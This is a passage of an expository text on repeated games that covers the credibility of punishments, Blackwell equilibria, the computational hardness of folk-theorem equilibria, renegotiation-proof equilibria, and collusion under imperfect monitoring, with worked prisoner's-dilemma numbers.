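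A patient player who threatens to play tit-for-tat would not want to carry out the threat. When both players use tit-for-tat and one defects, the other does better by forgiving than by retaliating if the discount factor δ is above 1/3. At δ = 0.9, retaliating starts a cycle of alternating defections worth an average of 1.11 per round, while cooperating once more restores mutual cooperation, worth 2. After mutual defection, tit-for-tat prescribes defecting forever, although a player would do better by cooperating once, which yields 0.89 per round on average.

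The repayment strategy avoids this because the original defector accepts the punishment, and both players then cooperate. Under tit-for-tat, the defector would instead retaliate as if the punishment were a new offence. The players need to remember who defected first, since they cannot tell from the other's last action whether a defection was an offence or a punishment.

### Punishments that must be unpredictable

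Sometimes punishers can hold a player to the minmax payoff only by randomising, as in matching pennies. Such punishments are harder to make credible because the other players can see which action a punisher took, but not the probabilities behind it. If one of the actions gives the punisher a higher payoff, they will take it every time, and the target can then predict it.

Fudenberg and Maskin remove the temptation by adjusting later payoffs. A punisher who happens to take an action with a higher payoff during the punishment gets a correspondingly smaller payoff afterwards, so all the actions are equally good overall. Abreu and colleagues get the same effect by letting the punisher's action change the odds of moving to a different final arrangement.

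The adjustment has to match the discount factor. If one action gives the punisher 1 more in this round, the continuation payoff after it must be lower by (1 - δ)/δ to keep the punisher indifferent. That is 0.111 at δ = 0.9 and 0.053 at δ = 0.95. If the players set the adjustment at 0.111 but the punisher's discount factor is 0.95, the later loss outweighs the gain, so the punisher always takes the action with the lower current payoff, and the punishment is predictable again.

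Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, ask which equilibria do not require this precision. In a Blackwell equilibrium, strategies remain optimal at every discount factor above some level. David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962 for decisions by a single person. People rarely know exactly how long a relationship will last or how patient the other side is. If a player is a group, such as a country or a political party, its members may also differ in patience, but the strategies in a Blackwell equilibrium are optimal for every member who is patient enough.

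In a Blackwell equilibrium, a player can randomise only between actions that give the same payoff in the current round. The total difference in payoff between two actions is the difference in the current round plus terms in δ, δ² and so on for later rounds. If a player randomises between them, this total must be 0, and in a Blackwell equilibrium it must be 0 across a whole range of discount factors. This is possible only if every term is 0, including the one for the current round. Changes in later payoffs therefore cannot make up for a difference in the current round.

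Letting punishers randomise only between actions that pay them the same weakens some punishments. In one example from Cavounidis and colleagues, a player's ordinary minmax payoff is 1/2, but holding the player to it requires the punisher to randomise between two actions, one of which always pays the punisher more. Under the restriction, the punisher can hold the player only to 3/4, and without randomising at all, only to 1. They prove a folk theorem that replaces the ordinary minmax payoff with the lowest payoff that punishers can impose under the restriction. Unlike the ordinary version, it needs a full-dimensional set of payoffs even for two players.

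In the prisoner's dilemma, nothing is lost by requiring equilibria to survive small changes in the discount factor, provided players see each other's actions clearly. Holding someone to the minmax payoff takes no randomising, and players patient enough to use grim trigger would still use it if they were more patient. The same is true of the repayment strategy, but tit-for-tat does not meet the requirement. Cavounidis and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Kalai, Samet and Stanford that if at least one player responds only to the other's past actions, an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma can survive small changes in the discount factor only if the players defect in every round.

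### Finding the equilibria

Players can know that an equilibrium exists without knowing how to find one. Finding one can be very hard even in a two-player game played once. Computer scientists have shown that the problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Repetition makes a Nash equilibrium easier to compute in two-player games. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned the folk theorem into an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game. The players need a plan that gives each of them at least the minmax payoff, and each needs a strategy that minmaxes the other. With two players, finding that strategy means solving a zero-sum game, and fast methods for that have existed for decades.

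With three or more players, the punishers must coordinate, and this advantage disappears. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) shows that even approximating the minmax payoff is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems widely believed to have none. The proof uses a game in which two punishers each name a region of a map and one of three colours for it, while the third player tries to guess a region that one of them named. The third player also wins if the punishers give the same region different colours or give neighbouring regions the same colour. If three colours are enough for the map, the punishers can hold the third player to the payoff from guessing at random. If not, they can't always avoid these mistakes without making their regions easier to guess, so the third player can get more. Finding the minmax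 payoff therefore settles whether three colours are enough.

Borgs and colleagues show that players can't avoid this difficulty by finding an equilibrium without computing the minmax payoffs. They take any two-player game and add a third player, called a kibitzer. In each round, the kibitzer picks one of the other two and suggests a different action. That player pays the kibitzer whatever they would have gained by following the suggestion, or receives whatever they would have lost. The payments cancel out and each player can guarantee at least 0, so everyone gets 0 in any equilibrium. But the kibitzer could make a profit if either of the others had a better action, so the two original players must be playing an equilibrium of their own one-round game, which is itself hard to find.

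This also affects players who learn as they play. With more than two players, no fast learning method that works for all games can be a best response to itself, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly.

In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but question its assumptions. Borgs and colleagues require the players to find their strategies quickly, but also require the equilibrium to deter deviations that no fast computer could work out. Their players also cannot remember private calculations from earlier rounds. Halpern and colleagues limit everyone, including deviators, to fast calculations and let the players remember a moderate amount. If public-key encryption is secure, as is usually assumed, the players can then quickly find an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small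 amount by deviating.

In their construction, the punishers coordinate in secret. After a deviation, they use their moves in the game to exchange an encrypted random number, which the deviator can see but not decode. They then feed this number into a function that produces seemingly random choices, which they can predict but the deviator cannot. This lets them easily compute the best way to minmax the deviator, and may let them hold the deviator to a lower payoff than they could by randomising separately.

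In the basic version, the punishment lasts forever and may hurt the punishers, so the threat is not credible. For a subgame-perfect version, Halpern and colleagues limit the length of the punishment, as Fudenberg and Maskin did. They also need the encryption keys to change regularly, because once the punishers have published a key, there is always some program that contains the matching secret, even if nobody could find that program in a reasonable time. A deviator with that program could escape the punishment, but only until the next change of keys.

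In *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Berker and Conitzer (2024) study a setting in which a deviator can escape punishment by finding a new partner who knows nothing about the past. Grim trigger cannot punish someone who leaves after defecting. They instead have every new partnership follow the same sequence of actions, which begins with a period of low payoffs that they call hazing. If either partner deviates, the partnership ends and both must begin the sequence again with someone else.

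In the running example, one round of mutual defection followed by permanent cooperation is enough if δ is at least 1/2. Here the threat lowers payoffs even when nobody deviates, because every partnership has to go through the hazing. At δ = 0.9, the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.8.

In games with more actions, patient players want the mildest hazing that still takes away more than a deviator can gain. Berker and Conitzer give a game in which full cooperation yields 8 per round and a deviator gains 6. Compared with full cooperation, one round of mutual defection loses a player 4, which is too little to deter deviation, and two rounds lose 8. One round of defection followed by one round of a partly cooperative action loses 7, the least that works. Finding the best combination resembles choosing coins that add up to a given sum, and the problem is NP-hard in general. However, Berker and Conitzer's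 exact algorithms run quickly in practice, and another of their algorithms finds solutions as close to the optimum as one likes.

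## Punishments that survive renegotiation

Grim trigger is credible when each player decides alone. But if the players can talk after a defection, one can suggest overlooking it this once, and they may go back to cooperating. A player who expects this is not deterred from defecting, because the continuation payoff is 2 either way.

A shorter punishment has the same weakness. If the players respond to a defection with one round of mutual defection at δ = 0.9, each has a continuation payoff of 1.8, but both would get 2 by skipping the punishment.

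Farrell and Maskin see an inconsistency in the usual argument for grim trigger. The argument is that players can sustain cooperation because the threat of endless defection is credible. But players who believe they can sustain cooperation would not give it up forever after one of them cheated once, even if they had agreed to. Economists also tend to assume that players settle on an efficient equilibrium, presumably because they discuss it beforehand. If players negotiate well before the game, they should negotiate just as well after a defection. That would make play after a defection more efficient but also weaken the threats that made cooperation possible.

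Renegotiation can also undo threats in games with a known last round. In the two-round example from the LSE handout, the players punish a deviation with an ending that gives them 1 each instead of 4. If they can talk before the last round, they will choose the better ending anyway, and the deviator keeps the gain of 1.

### The weak and strong versions

Farrell and Maskin look for equilibria that the players would have no reason to renegotiate. A continuation equilibrium is the part of an equilibrium that follows a given history. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuation equilibria gives both players more than another. If one did, the players would switch to it when they were supposed to play the worse one, because they already accept both as credible ways to play.

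Under weak renegotiation-proofness, a past defection can still change which continuation the players follow, but it cannot make both of them worse off. Subgame perfection lacks this restriction, so a defection can commit the players to an equilibrium that both of them dislike.

Weak renegotiation-proofness is easy to satisfy. Mutual defection in every round qualifies because it has only one continuation, so there is no other to compare it with. Both players would prefer to cooperate, but cooperation is not part of that equilibrium. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if it is weakly renegotiation-proof and none of its continuations gives both players less than they would get in another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection fails this test when the players are patient.

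### Punishing without a loss

For two players, Farrell and Maskin's main theorem describes the payoffs that patient players can sustain in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Take target payoffs that are feasible and give each player more than the minmax payoff. Suppose that for each player, as a possible offender, there is a pair of stage-game actions with two properties:

- Against the punisher's action, the offender gets less than the offender's target payoff, even with the best possible reply.
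- When both play the pair, the punisher gets at least the punisher's own target payoff.

The target payoffs are then weakly renegotiation-proof if δ is close enough to 1. These conditions are also nearly necessary, since every weakly renegotiation-proof payoff pair has punishments of this kind, except that the offender's best reply may yield exactly the target payoff.

The players use the punishment pair for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original plan. If the offender does not comply, the punishment starts over. If the punisher fails to punish, the players drop the original offence and punish the punisher instead. During the punishment, the offender's continuation payoff rises towards the target, while the punisher's falls towards it or stays level, so at no point would both players gain by switching to a later or earlier stage of the plan.

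The punisher cannot lose by punishing. The punishment that is worst for the first player must give the second player, who carries it out, at least the target payoff, or both players would prefer to return to the plan. If the second player had to make a sacrifice in the opening round, the remaining rounds would be better for the second player than the punishment as a whole, and no worse for the first, since no continuation is worse for the first player than this punishment. The players would then have reason to skip the opening round. This rules out a device that many folk theorem proofs rely on, in which a punisher accepts a loss now in return for better payoffs later.

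In the harsh-and-mild game, the folk theorem covers payoffs of 0.1 each, but weak renegotiation-proofness excludes them. A player who is harsh often enough to hold the other below 1 always gets less than the other could get. To punish the first player, that player's target must be at least what they could get under punishment, and the second player's target must be no more than what they get as the punisher. The second player's target must therefore be lower than the first's. Reversing the roles shows that the first player's target must be lower than the second's. Both cannot be true, so the only weakly renegotiation-proof payoffs are 1 each, which the players get by always being mild.

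The theorem's original proof contains an error. The plan must not have Pareto-ranked continuations, even before anyone deviates. This is easy to arrange if players can toss a public coin, or if a single pair of actions gives the target payoffs in every round. Otherwise, Farrell and Maskin have the players randomise independently to reach a suitable payoff pair on the line from the punishment payoffs through the target. Günther's *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017) shows that such a pair need not exist.

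In Günther's counterexample, one outcome gives the players (2, 2), another gives (4, 0) and the other two give both players 0. A public lottery could produce average payoffs of (2.5, 1). If the players instead randomise independently and the second player gets 1, the first gets at most about 1.34. Günther proposed a new proof that kept the original conditions. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019), the published correction, proves the result under slightly more demanding conditions. The problem does not arise for mutual cooperation in the running example, since the players get (2, 2) by repeating one pair of actions.

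### The repayment strategy

The actions in a repayment round form a punishment pair that meets both conditions of the theorem. The offender can get at most 0, by refusing, and the punisher gets 3. The table shows what each player gets by following the strategy and by departing from it for one round.

| Situation | Strategy prescribes | Payoff from following | Payoff from departing once | Following is best if |
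|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repayment is due | Cooperate | 2 | 3 - 4δ + 3δ² | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| This player owes a repayment | Cooperate | 3δ - 1 | δ(3δ - 1) | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| The other player owes a repayment | Defect | 3 - δ | 2 | Always |

In the top row, a player who deviates gets 3 in the current round, -1 in the next and 2 in every later round. In the bottom row, the wronged player could forgive the offender by cooperating, but would then get 2 in that round instead of 3.

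The strategy is therefore subgame-perfect whenever δ ≥ 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger. The next table compares punishments at δ = 0.9, where each player gets 2 if nobody has defected.

| Response to a defection | Defector's continuation payoff | Other player's continuation payoff | Would both gain by forgetting it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| One round of mutual defection | 1.8 | 1.8 | Yes |
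| Repayment | 1.7 | 2.1 | No |

Repayment is slightly harsher on the defector than a round of mutual defection, but the wronged player profits from it. If the defector apologises and suggests that they both cooperate immediately, the wronged player would get a payoff of 2 instead of 3 in the next round by agreeing.

The strategy has three possible continuations: mutual cooperation, repayment by the first player and repayment by the second. At δ = 0.9, their payoffs are (2, 2), (1.7, 2.1) and (2.1, 1.7), so no two of them are Pareto-ranked. All three lie on the Pareto frontier, because a repayment round is efficient. No feasible alternative is better for both players at any point, so the equilibrium is also strongly renegotiation-proof.

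Eric van Damme published this result in 1989. Farrell and Maskin (1989) acknowledge in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* that it contradicted a claim in notes one of them had circulated several years earlier. They call the prisoner's dilemma atypical because a player can hold the offender to the minmax payoff while getting more than any individually rational arrangement would give. The punisher gets 3 per round, compared with at most 8/3 under such an arrangement.

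The punishment pair works for any target payoffs above 0, so the weak version excludes almost nothing in this game. Patient players could still agree on 0.1 each and enforce it through repayment. The strong version leaves only efficient payoffs, but these include unequal ones such as (2.5, 0.5), so renegotiation-proofness alone does not determine how the players divide the gains from cooperation.

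### Where the requirement binds

In other games, punishing an offender usually lowers the punisher's own payoff, which limits the efficient outcomes the players can sustain. The next table gives the range of the first player's payoff in efficient equilibria when players are very patient. In the two duopolies, total profit is 1, so the payoff is also the firm's share.

| Game | Folk theorem | Weakly renegotiation-proof | Strongly renegotiation-proof |
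|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0 to 8/3 | 0 to 8/3 | 0 to 8/3 |
| Cournot duopoly | 0 to 1 | 1/9 to 8/9 | 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Bertrand duopoly | 0 to 1 | 0.318 to 0.682 | No equilibrium exists |
| Advertising game | 0 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Stone-scissors-paper variant | 1/3 to 2/3 | None | None |

In the Cournot duopoly, two firms with no costs choose how much to produce, and the price is 2 minus their total output. A firm could punish its rival by producing enough to drive the price to 0, but then neither firm would earn anything, so both would want to stop. For the punishment to last, the punisher has to produce enough to leave the offender little to gain while still earning its own normal share.

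Suppose the offender's normal share is 1/9 and the punisher's is 8/9. If the punisher produces 4/3 and the offender produces nothing, the price is 2/3 and the punisher earns 8/9. The offender could earn at most 1/9 by deviating, so both requirements are met exactly. If the offender's share were any smaller, the punisher would have to produce more to deter it, which would lower the punisher's profit below its share.

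The strong version allows a narrower range of profit shares in this game because punishments must not waste any profit. The punisher therefore produces 1, the output that maximises joint profit, while the offender produces nothing. The offender could get 1/4 by cheating on this punishment, so its normal share must be higher than that.

In the Bertrand duopoly, the firms choose prices instead, and the firm with the lower price gets all the customers. If the punisher sets a definite price, the offender can undercut it by a tiny amount and take almost all the profit the punisher would have made. So no definite price can both hurt the offender and protect the punisher's profit, and the only surviving outcome would be zero profit for both.

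The punisher can do better by randomising its price so that the offender cannot expect more than some amount x, whatever price it sets. Farrell and Maskin calculate that the punisher can then earn up to x(1 - ln x), where ln is the natural logarithm. If x is the offender's normal share, the punisher's share is 1 - x, so the punishment works only if x(1 - ln x) is at least 1 - x. This requires x to be at least about 0.318, so each firm must normally get almost a third of the profit.

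This calculation assumes that players can see each other's probabilities as well as the resulting prices. Farrell and Maskin thought the assumption was not strictly necessary, but *Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici 2018) shows that it can matter a great deal. If players see only the chosen actions, later payoffs have to vary with the punisher's action, as in the folk theorem proofs. Some of those later payoffs may be better for both players than others, which the weak version forbids. In one of the paper's examples, no efficient weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium exists as a result, and the players can only repeat an inefficient stage-game equilibrium.

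The advertising game limits each player's payoff in a different way. Two firms choose between high, low and "dirty" advertising. A firm that advertises heavily while its rival advertises little gets 3 and the rival gets 0. Dirty advertising turns a rival's heavy campaign against it, so the dirty advertiser gets 2 and the rival gets -2. Punishing an offender with dirty advertising gives the punisher 2, and no other punishment that is harsh enough gives more. A firm that gets more than 2 under the agreement would therefore be worse off if it punished.

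Farrell and Maskin's most extreme example is a variant of stone-scissors-paper in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they make the same choice. If both choose at random, each gets 1/3. They could get 1/2 each by taking turns to win, but not in any weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

If the second player punishes the first by using some mixture of the three choices, the first player can pick whatever beats the most likely choice and win whenever the second player makes it. The second player wins only by making the one choice that beats the first player's, which is no more likely. An offender can thus always get at least as much as the punisher. For each player to be able to punish the other, the two target payoffs must be equal. This applies to every continuation, and since none may be better than another for both players, all continuations must give the same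 payoffs. No continuation can then serve as a punishment, so the players repeat the stage-game equilibrium.

The failure depends on exact ties in the payoffs. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that a generic two-player game with finitely many actions has an efficient weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium when δ is close enough to 1. "Generic" means that some arbitrarily small change in payoffs turns any exception into a game that has such an equilibrium. Their proof builds on Farrell and Maskin's theorem. The result guarantees that some efficient equilibrium exists, but not that it divides payoffs equally or that the punishments supporting it are efficient.

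### When players can pay each other

Strongly renegotiation-proof equilibria may not exist, as in the Bertrand duopoly. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, Baliga and Evans (2000) study a model in which each player receives a large sum in every round and can give any part of it to the other. They show that such equilibria always exist and are approximately efficient if the players are patient. A fine compensates the punisher for carrying out a punishment that would otherwise be unattractive to both sides.

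The players need to combine fines with some inefficient play. If they kept cooperating and only fined the offender, the offender could refuse to pay and defect as well. Each player could therefore secure at least the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. In the running example this is 3 each, or 6 in total, but mutual cooperation yields only 4 in total.

If the players can pay each other, the repayment round is no longer efficient. It gives them a total of 2, while mutual cooperation plus a cash payment gives them 4, so both would prefer to settle the debt in cash.

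Baliga and Evans also discuss objections to the strong version. An equilibrium may fail the test because both players would do better in another one, even though that other equilibrium would not itself survive renegotiation. Real offenders might also find a punishment unfair and refuse to pay even when refusing hurts them, especially if the punisher profits a lot. Baliga and Evans reply that it is hard to call the terms unfair to somebody who accepted them and then broke them. Patient players can sustain any efficient payoffs above the minmax, so the strong version does not pick out one division of the gains.

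### Other ideas of what players would renegotiate

Economists disagree about which alternatives players would take seriously after a defection. Experimenters have tested what people do when they can talk at that point, but the theories differ mainly in their assumptions about that communication.

Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently developed the weak version, which they called internal consistency. According to Farrell and Maskin, Bernheim and Ray then took a different route from the strong version. Players might resist moving from one consistent set of equilibria to another that is better for both at some point if a chain of similar moves would bring them back to where they started. A set is acceptable if such a chain leads back to it from every set that beats it. At least one acceptable set always exists, but Farrell and Maskin doubt whether players would find the reasoning convincing.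 In the prisoner's dilemma, at some intermediate discount factors, only equilibria that cycle between different actions qualify.

In David Pearce's approach, players may accept a punishment that is bad for both of them if they cannot sustain cooperation without it. They reject an equilibrium only if even the worst continuation in some other self-enforcing set would be better for both. In the running example at δ = 0.9, the highest continuation payoff that deters a player from defecting from mutual cooperation is 1.89. Suppose a defection triggers a punishment that leaves both players at 1.89. Both would like to go back to 2, but no system that sustains cooperation could keep both above 1.89 after every history, so on Pearce's view they have no better system to move to.

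The required loss in this example shrinks as δ rises, and Pearce found more generally that the loss from requiring renegotiation-proofness disappears as players become very patient. Dilip Abreu and Pearce, later joined by Ennio Stacchetti, developed related criteria. Under these criteria, players judge a whole system of rewards and punishments, whereas Farrell and Maskin's players compare the particular continuations available at the moment.

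Other theorists assumed that a social norm keeps some of its force even after the players agree to depart from it. Peter DeMarzo let any player insist on returning to the original equilibrium at any time, so an agreement to skip a punishment lasts only if all the players continue to prefer it at every later point. Under this rule, patient players can sustain every efficient payoff above the minmax in all games. In a class of two-player games, they can also sustain the inefficient payoffs above the minmax.

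Geir Asheim showed how a norm can deter renegotiation if it still applies after players agree to set it aside. Suppose two players are supposed to defect after an offence but agree to cooperate instead. One could defect anyway, take the payoff of 3 and then call for a return to the norm. The norm prescribed defection, so the player who broke the new agreement faces no further punishment, and the one who trusted it has lost 1. If both players expect this, neither will agree to forget the offence.

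*Reneging and Renegotiation* assumes that players distrust somebody who has already cheated. If the other player doesn't believe the offender's promise to cooperate, the two players cannot simply return to cooperation, so the threat of losing it remains credible. This assumption allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach in some games, but in others it rules out efficient equilibria even for very patient players.

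### When rejecting a proposal pays

Apart from the norms of DeMarzo and Asheim, these definitions largely leave out what happens if one player proposes to forget a punishment and the other refuses. Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, model the talks explicitly. The players negotiate at the beginning of each period, can pay each other, and divide the surplus from an agreement. If the talks fail, they may play in a way that is bad for both. Miller and Watson assume that play after failed talks does not depend on who proposed what or who refused. Together with unlimited payments, this assumption leads to efficient outcomes.

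Safronov and Strulovici drop this assumption. In their model, after each round there is some chance that one of the two players can propose a new way to continue. If the other player accepts, they follow the proposal, and if not, they continue with some equilibrium that may depend on who made it. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2014), the earliest version of their work, compares such a proposal to a bribe that would benefit both parties. An official who rejects and exposes the bribe may be rewarded, while the person who offered it may be penalized.

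Suppose two players in the running example are stuck with payoffs of 0.1 each, and one proposes to cooperate for 2 each. Under a norm that punishes such proposals, the other player can reject the offer and get about 2.63, while the proposer stays at 0.1. The other player therefore prefers to reject, and the proposer gains nothing by asking. Because the payoffs after rejection lie on the Pareto frontier, no other offer could make both players better off than rejection does.

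Their theorem shows when players can use such rewards. Let P₁ be the individually rational payoff pair best for the first player, and P₂ the one best for the second. Patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give the first player more than P₂ does and the second player more than P₁ does. If they can also make proposals very frequently, they cannot sustain payoffs below these limits.

In the running example, P₁ is (8/3, 0) and P₂ is (0, 8/3). The limits are therefore 0 for each player, the same as the minmax payoffs, so everything that the folk theorem allows survives, including wasteful arrangements and punishments that hurt both players. Players who share a norm that rewards whoever refuses to forgive therefore don't need the repayment strategy to protect cooperation from renegotiation.

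The theorem gives the opposite answer in the harsh-and-mild game. Both players do best at (1, 1), so neither could get a larger reward for rejecting a proposal to be mild. Some waste can persist if chances to propose are rarer. Let q be the average number of chances in 1/(1 - δ) rounds. Each player's payoff must then be at least q/(2 + q) of the way from the minmax payoff to the limit. In this game, payoffs of 0.1 each are impossible if q is above about 0.22 and the players are patient enough. At δ = 0.99, a q of 0.22 means roughly one chance in 450 rounds.

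In stone-scissors-paper, the result depends strongly on how rejected proposals are treated. Under the weak version, the players can only repeat the stage-game equilibrium. In Safronov and Strulovici's model, each player's limit is 1/3, again equal to the minmax payoff, so patient players can sustain taking turns to win, which gives them 1/2 each. If a player proposes to call off a punishment, the other can get a payoff close to 2/3 by refusing.

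Conflict between the players makes it possible to reward those who reject a proposed change, and money adds to the conflict. If players whose interests coincide gain the ability to pay each other, they can fine anyone who suggests a change and give the fine to whoever rejects it. Inefficient norms that could not have lasted before may then survive. Baliga and Evans concluded instead that money leads to efficiency, because in their framework the players always move to an equilibrium that is credible and better for both. Safronov and Strulovici argue that an inefficient tradition can last partly because the community treats anyone who questions it as disrespectful or treasonous.

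In a more recent version of their work, *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov 2025), renegotiation is much more favourable to efficiency. In its model, players always agree on efficient cooperation when they get the chance to talk, and those chances come as often as cooperation allows, so they use the shortest punishment that still deters cheating. In a price cartel, a shorter price war means that each firm needs a larger share of the profit to keep from cheating. The shortest possible price war is the one at which these minimum shares add up to the whole profit, so the division of profit is essentially unique.

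In this model, each player's payoff is proportional to what the player could gain by deviating. A cartel member may thus want to cut its costs, because cheating would become more profitable and the firm could claim a larger share. In a joint project, lower costs can hurt a player by reducing what the player could gain from not contributing. The result holds only for two players who do not randomise during punishments, and only where cooperation requires an inefficient punishment. Safronov notes that renegotiation therefore has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

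### Three or more players

In games with three or more players, some players may renegotiate without the others. Farrell and Maskin's results extend to these games, but they doubt that their definitions suit them, because the definitions only consider changes that everyone agrees to. Even when everyone takes part, a group may have no usable punishment. In the three-player coin game from Fudenberg and Maskin's article, any punishment hurts all three players equally, so all three would want to call it off.

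Secret deals are a particular concern when a group punishes someone together. Suppose a firm's two workers will both quit if it fails to pay either of them. This threat is stronger than if only the unpaid worker quit, but the firm could privately persuade each worker to stay. Economic historians have raised the same problem for medieval merchant guilds, whose embargo against a ruler could fail if individual merchants made their own arrangements with him.

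Ali, Miller and Yang (2017) are more optimistic in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*. They model a community in which pairs of members meet at random times and choose how much effort to make for each other. If everyone sees what happens in every meeting, the members can sustain as much cooperation as they could without renegotiation. After someone cheats, the cheater does a favour for the next partner they meet and gets nothing in return, while everyone else keeps cooperating. This extends the repayment strategy to a group, and the next partner has no reason to refuse the favour. Ali and colleagues think earlier authors found renegotiation more damaging partly because they assumed both partners would behave alike during a punishment.

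The result changes somewhat if members see only what happens in their own meetings. Cooperation then usually relies on contagion, in which anyone who meets a cheater stops cooperating with everybody, until the whole community has stopped. Two partners in this situation would often prefer to resume cooperating. Ali and colleagues exclude equilibria in which two partners could secretly agree on something better for both, based on what they both know. This restriction reduces cooperation somewhat, but the lost share of the total benefit approaches zero as the community grows.

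A firm that deals with many workers loses nothing to renegotiation, even if each worker sees only their own dealings with the firm, as long as the workers can talk to each other. The group punishes only the firm, since each worker's incentives come from their relationship with the firm. If the firm cheats and then tries to strike a private deal with a worker who knows about it, the terms of that deal can punish the firm as severely as possible.

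When the whole group votes on new arrangements, the voting rule affects which norms last. Safronov and Strulovici construct games in which no norm can last under simple majority rule, because some majority always wants to change it. Requiring more votes makes norms more stable, including inefficient ones.

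## Punishing by mistake when actions are seen imperfectly

So far, players have always seen what the others did. They never had to carry out an effective threat, so a harsh one did no more damage than a mild one. Often, though, players see only a rough sign of each other's actions. A shopkeeper who loses customers may not know whether a rival has secretly cut prices or people are buying less. If the shopkeeper never reacts, the rival can undercut without consequence, but reacting will sometimes mean punishing a rival who did nothing wrong, and the harshness of the punishment then matters.

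Economists call what players can observe monitoring. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal, which may be misleading, such as a market price. Under private monitoring, each player gets a separate signal and does not know what the others saw.

### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel of firms that sell the same product and secretly choose how much to produce. The market price is a public signal that depends on their total output and on a random change in demand that no firm observes. A low price could result from a firm overproducing or from low demand.

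The firms agree on a restricted output for each firm, a trigger price and a length for price wars. They produce the restricted outputs until the price falls below the trigger. Then they all switch to the stage-game equilibrium (the Cournot outputs) for the agreed number of periods, whatever the price does, and afterwards return to the restricted outputs.

A firm that secretly produces a little more earns more now, but also makes it more likely that the price will fall below the trigger and start a price war. In equilibrium, the gain exactly balances the expected loss from that added risk. Every firm can work this out, so every firm knows that the others have complied. Because nobody cheats, the price falls below the trigger only when demand is weak, but this still starts a price war.

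The firms fight a price war even when they know that no firm cheated, because if they ignored low prices, extra output would carry no risk and each firm would overproduce. Since the war is a stage-game equilibrium, no firm gains by staying out of it alone. But they would all gain by skipping it together, so the threat would not survive renegotiation.

Let π be a firm's profit per period during collusion, c its profit during a price war, F the chance in each collusive period that a war starts, and T - 1 the number of periods it lasts. The firm's average payoff is then

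c + (π - c) × (1 - δ) / (1 - δ + (δ - δᵀ) × F)

Longer or more frequent wars lower this payoff. Porter found in a separate article that firms in the best arrangement of this kind give up some profit in normal periods to have fewer or shorter wars.

In Green and Porter's model, repeated price wars are part of a stable cartel. Observers had usually taken a price collapse as a sign that a cartel was failing, and some concluded that regulators did not need to step in. Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, a 2.5% chance each week that a war starts, and wars lasting ten weeks, which means about one war a year. Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s were similar. Green and Porter admit that few industries fit their assumptions, one of which is that firms cannot single out a suspect for punishment.

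### What a false alarm costs

Suppose that the players in the running example see a public alarm. A defection always sets it off, but it also goes off in 2% of rounds in which both cooperated. For simplicity, there are no false alarms during a punishment. The formula above gives the average payoffs, with π = 2, c = 0, F = 0.02 and δ = 0.9. Grim trigger, which punishes with an endless price war, yields 1.69, because a false alarm ends cooperation for good after 50 rounds on average. Punishing with only one round of mutual defection yields 1.96.

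Repayment requires an alarm that points to one player. Suppose a true alarm always points to the defector, and a false alarm is equally likely to point to either player. If the blamed player then repays for one round, the average payoff is 1.98.

| Response to an alarm | Combined payoff lost per false alarm | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 4 in every later round | 1.69 |
| One round of mutual defection | 4 | 1.96 |
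| One round of repayment | 2 | 1.98 |
| Fine of 1.2, paid to the other player | 0 | 2 |

The last row assumes that the players can pay each other and that they defect forever if somebody refuses to pay. The fine deters defection because paying 1.2 in the next round is equivalent to losing 1.08 now, which is more than the gain of 1 from defecting.

Mutual defection destroys value, since neither player gains what the other loses. A fine only moves value from one player to the other, so a fine imposed by mistake doesn't lower their combined payoff. Repayment transfers some value and destroys the rest, since the blamed player loses 3 and the other player gains only 1.

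Players who can punish only by destroying value cannot avoid a certain minimum loss. Let f be the chance of an alarm when both cooperate and d the chance when one defects. Let L be the amount by which an alarm lowers each player's continuation payoff. Defecting gains 1 and raises the chance of an alarm from f to d, so it does not pay if

(1 - δ) × 1 ≤ δ × (d - f) × L

Cooperating players lose L with probability f in every round. If they choose the smallest L that still deters, their average payoff is

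2 - f / (d - f)

With a 2% chance of a false alarm and certain detection, this is 1.98. The players can reach it by ignoring many alarms. At δ = 0.9, they could punish about 57% of alarms with one round of mutual defection, or about 6% with grim trigger. Repayment after about 37% of alarms would give slightly more, 1.99.

The discount factor does not appear in the result. More patient players can use milder punishments, but they also care more about future false alarms, and the two effects cancel out. To do better, players need better signals, and a low rate of false alarms is not enough if a defection barely raises the chance of an alarm. In an example from Cavounidis and colleagues, a bad signal has a 10% chance if both players cooperate and a 20% chance if one defects. With the payoffs of the running example, the formula gives 1, half of what cooperation is worth.

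In that example, the players can do slightly better by defecting now and then on purpose. A bad signal is very likely if both defect, so a player who sometimes defects makes it easier to catch the other defecting. But the players must then match later payoffs exactly to the discount factor, and the equilibria that Cavounidis and colleagues favour do not allow this.

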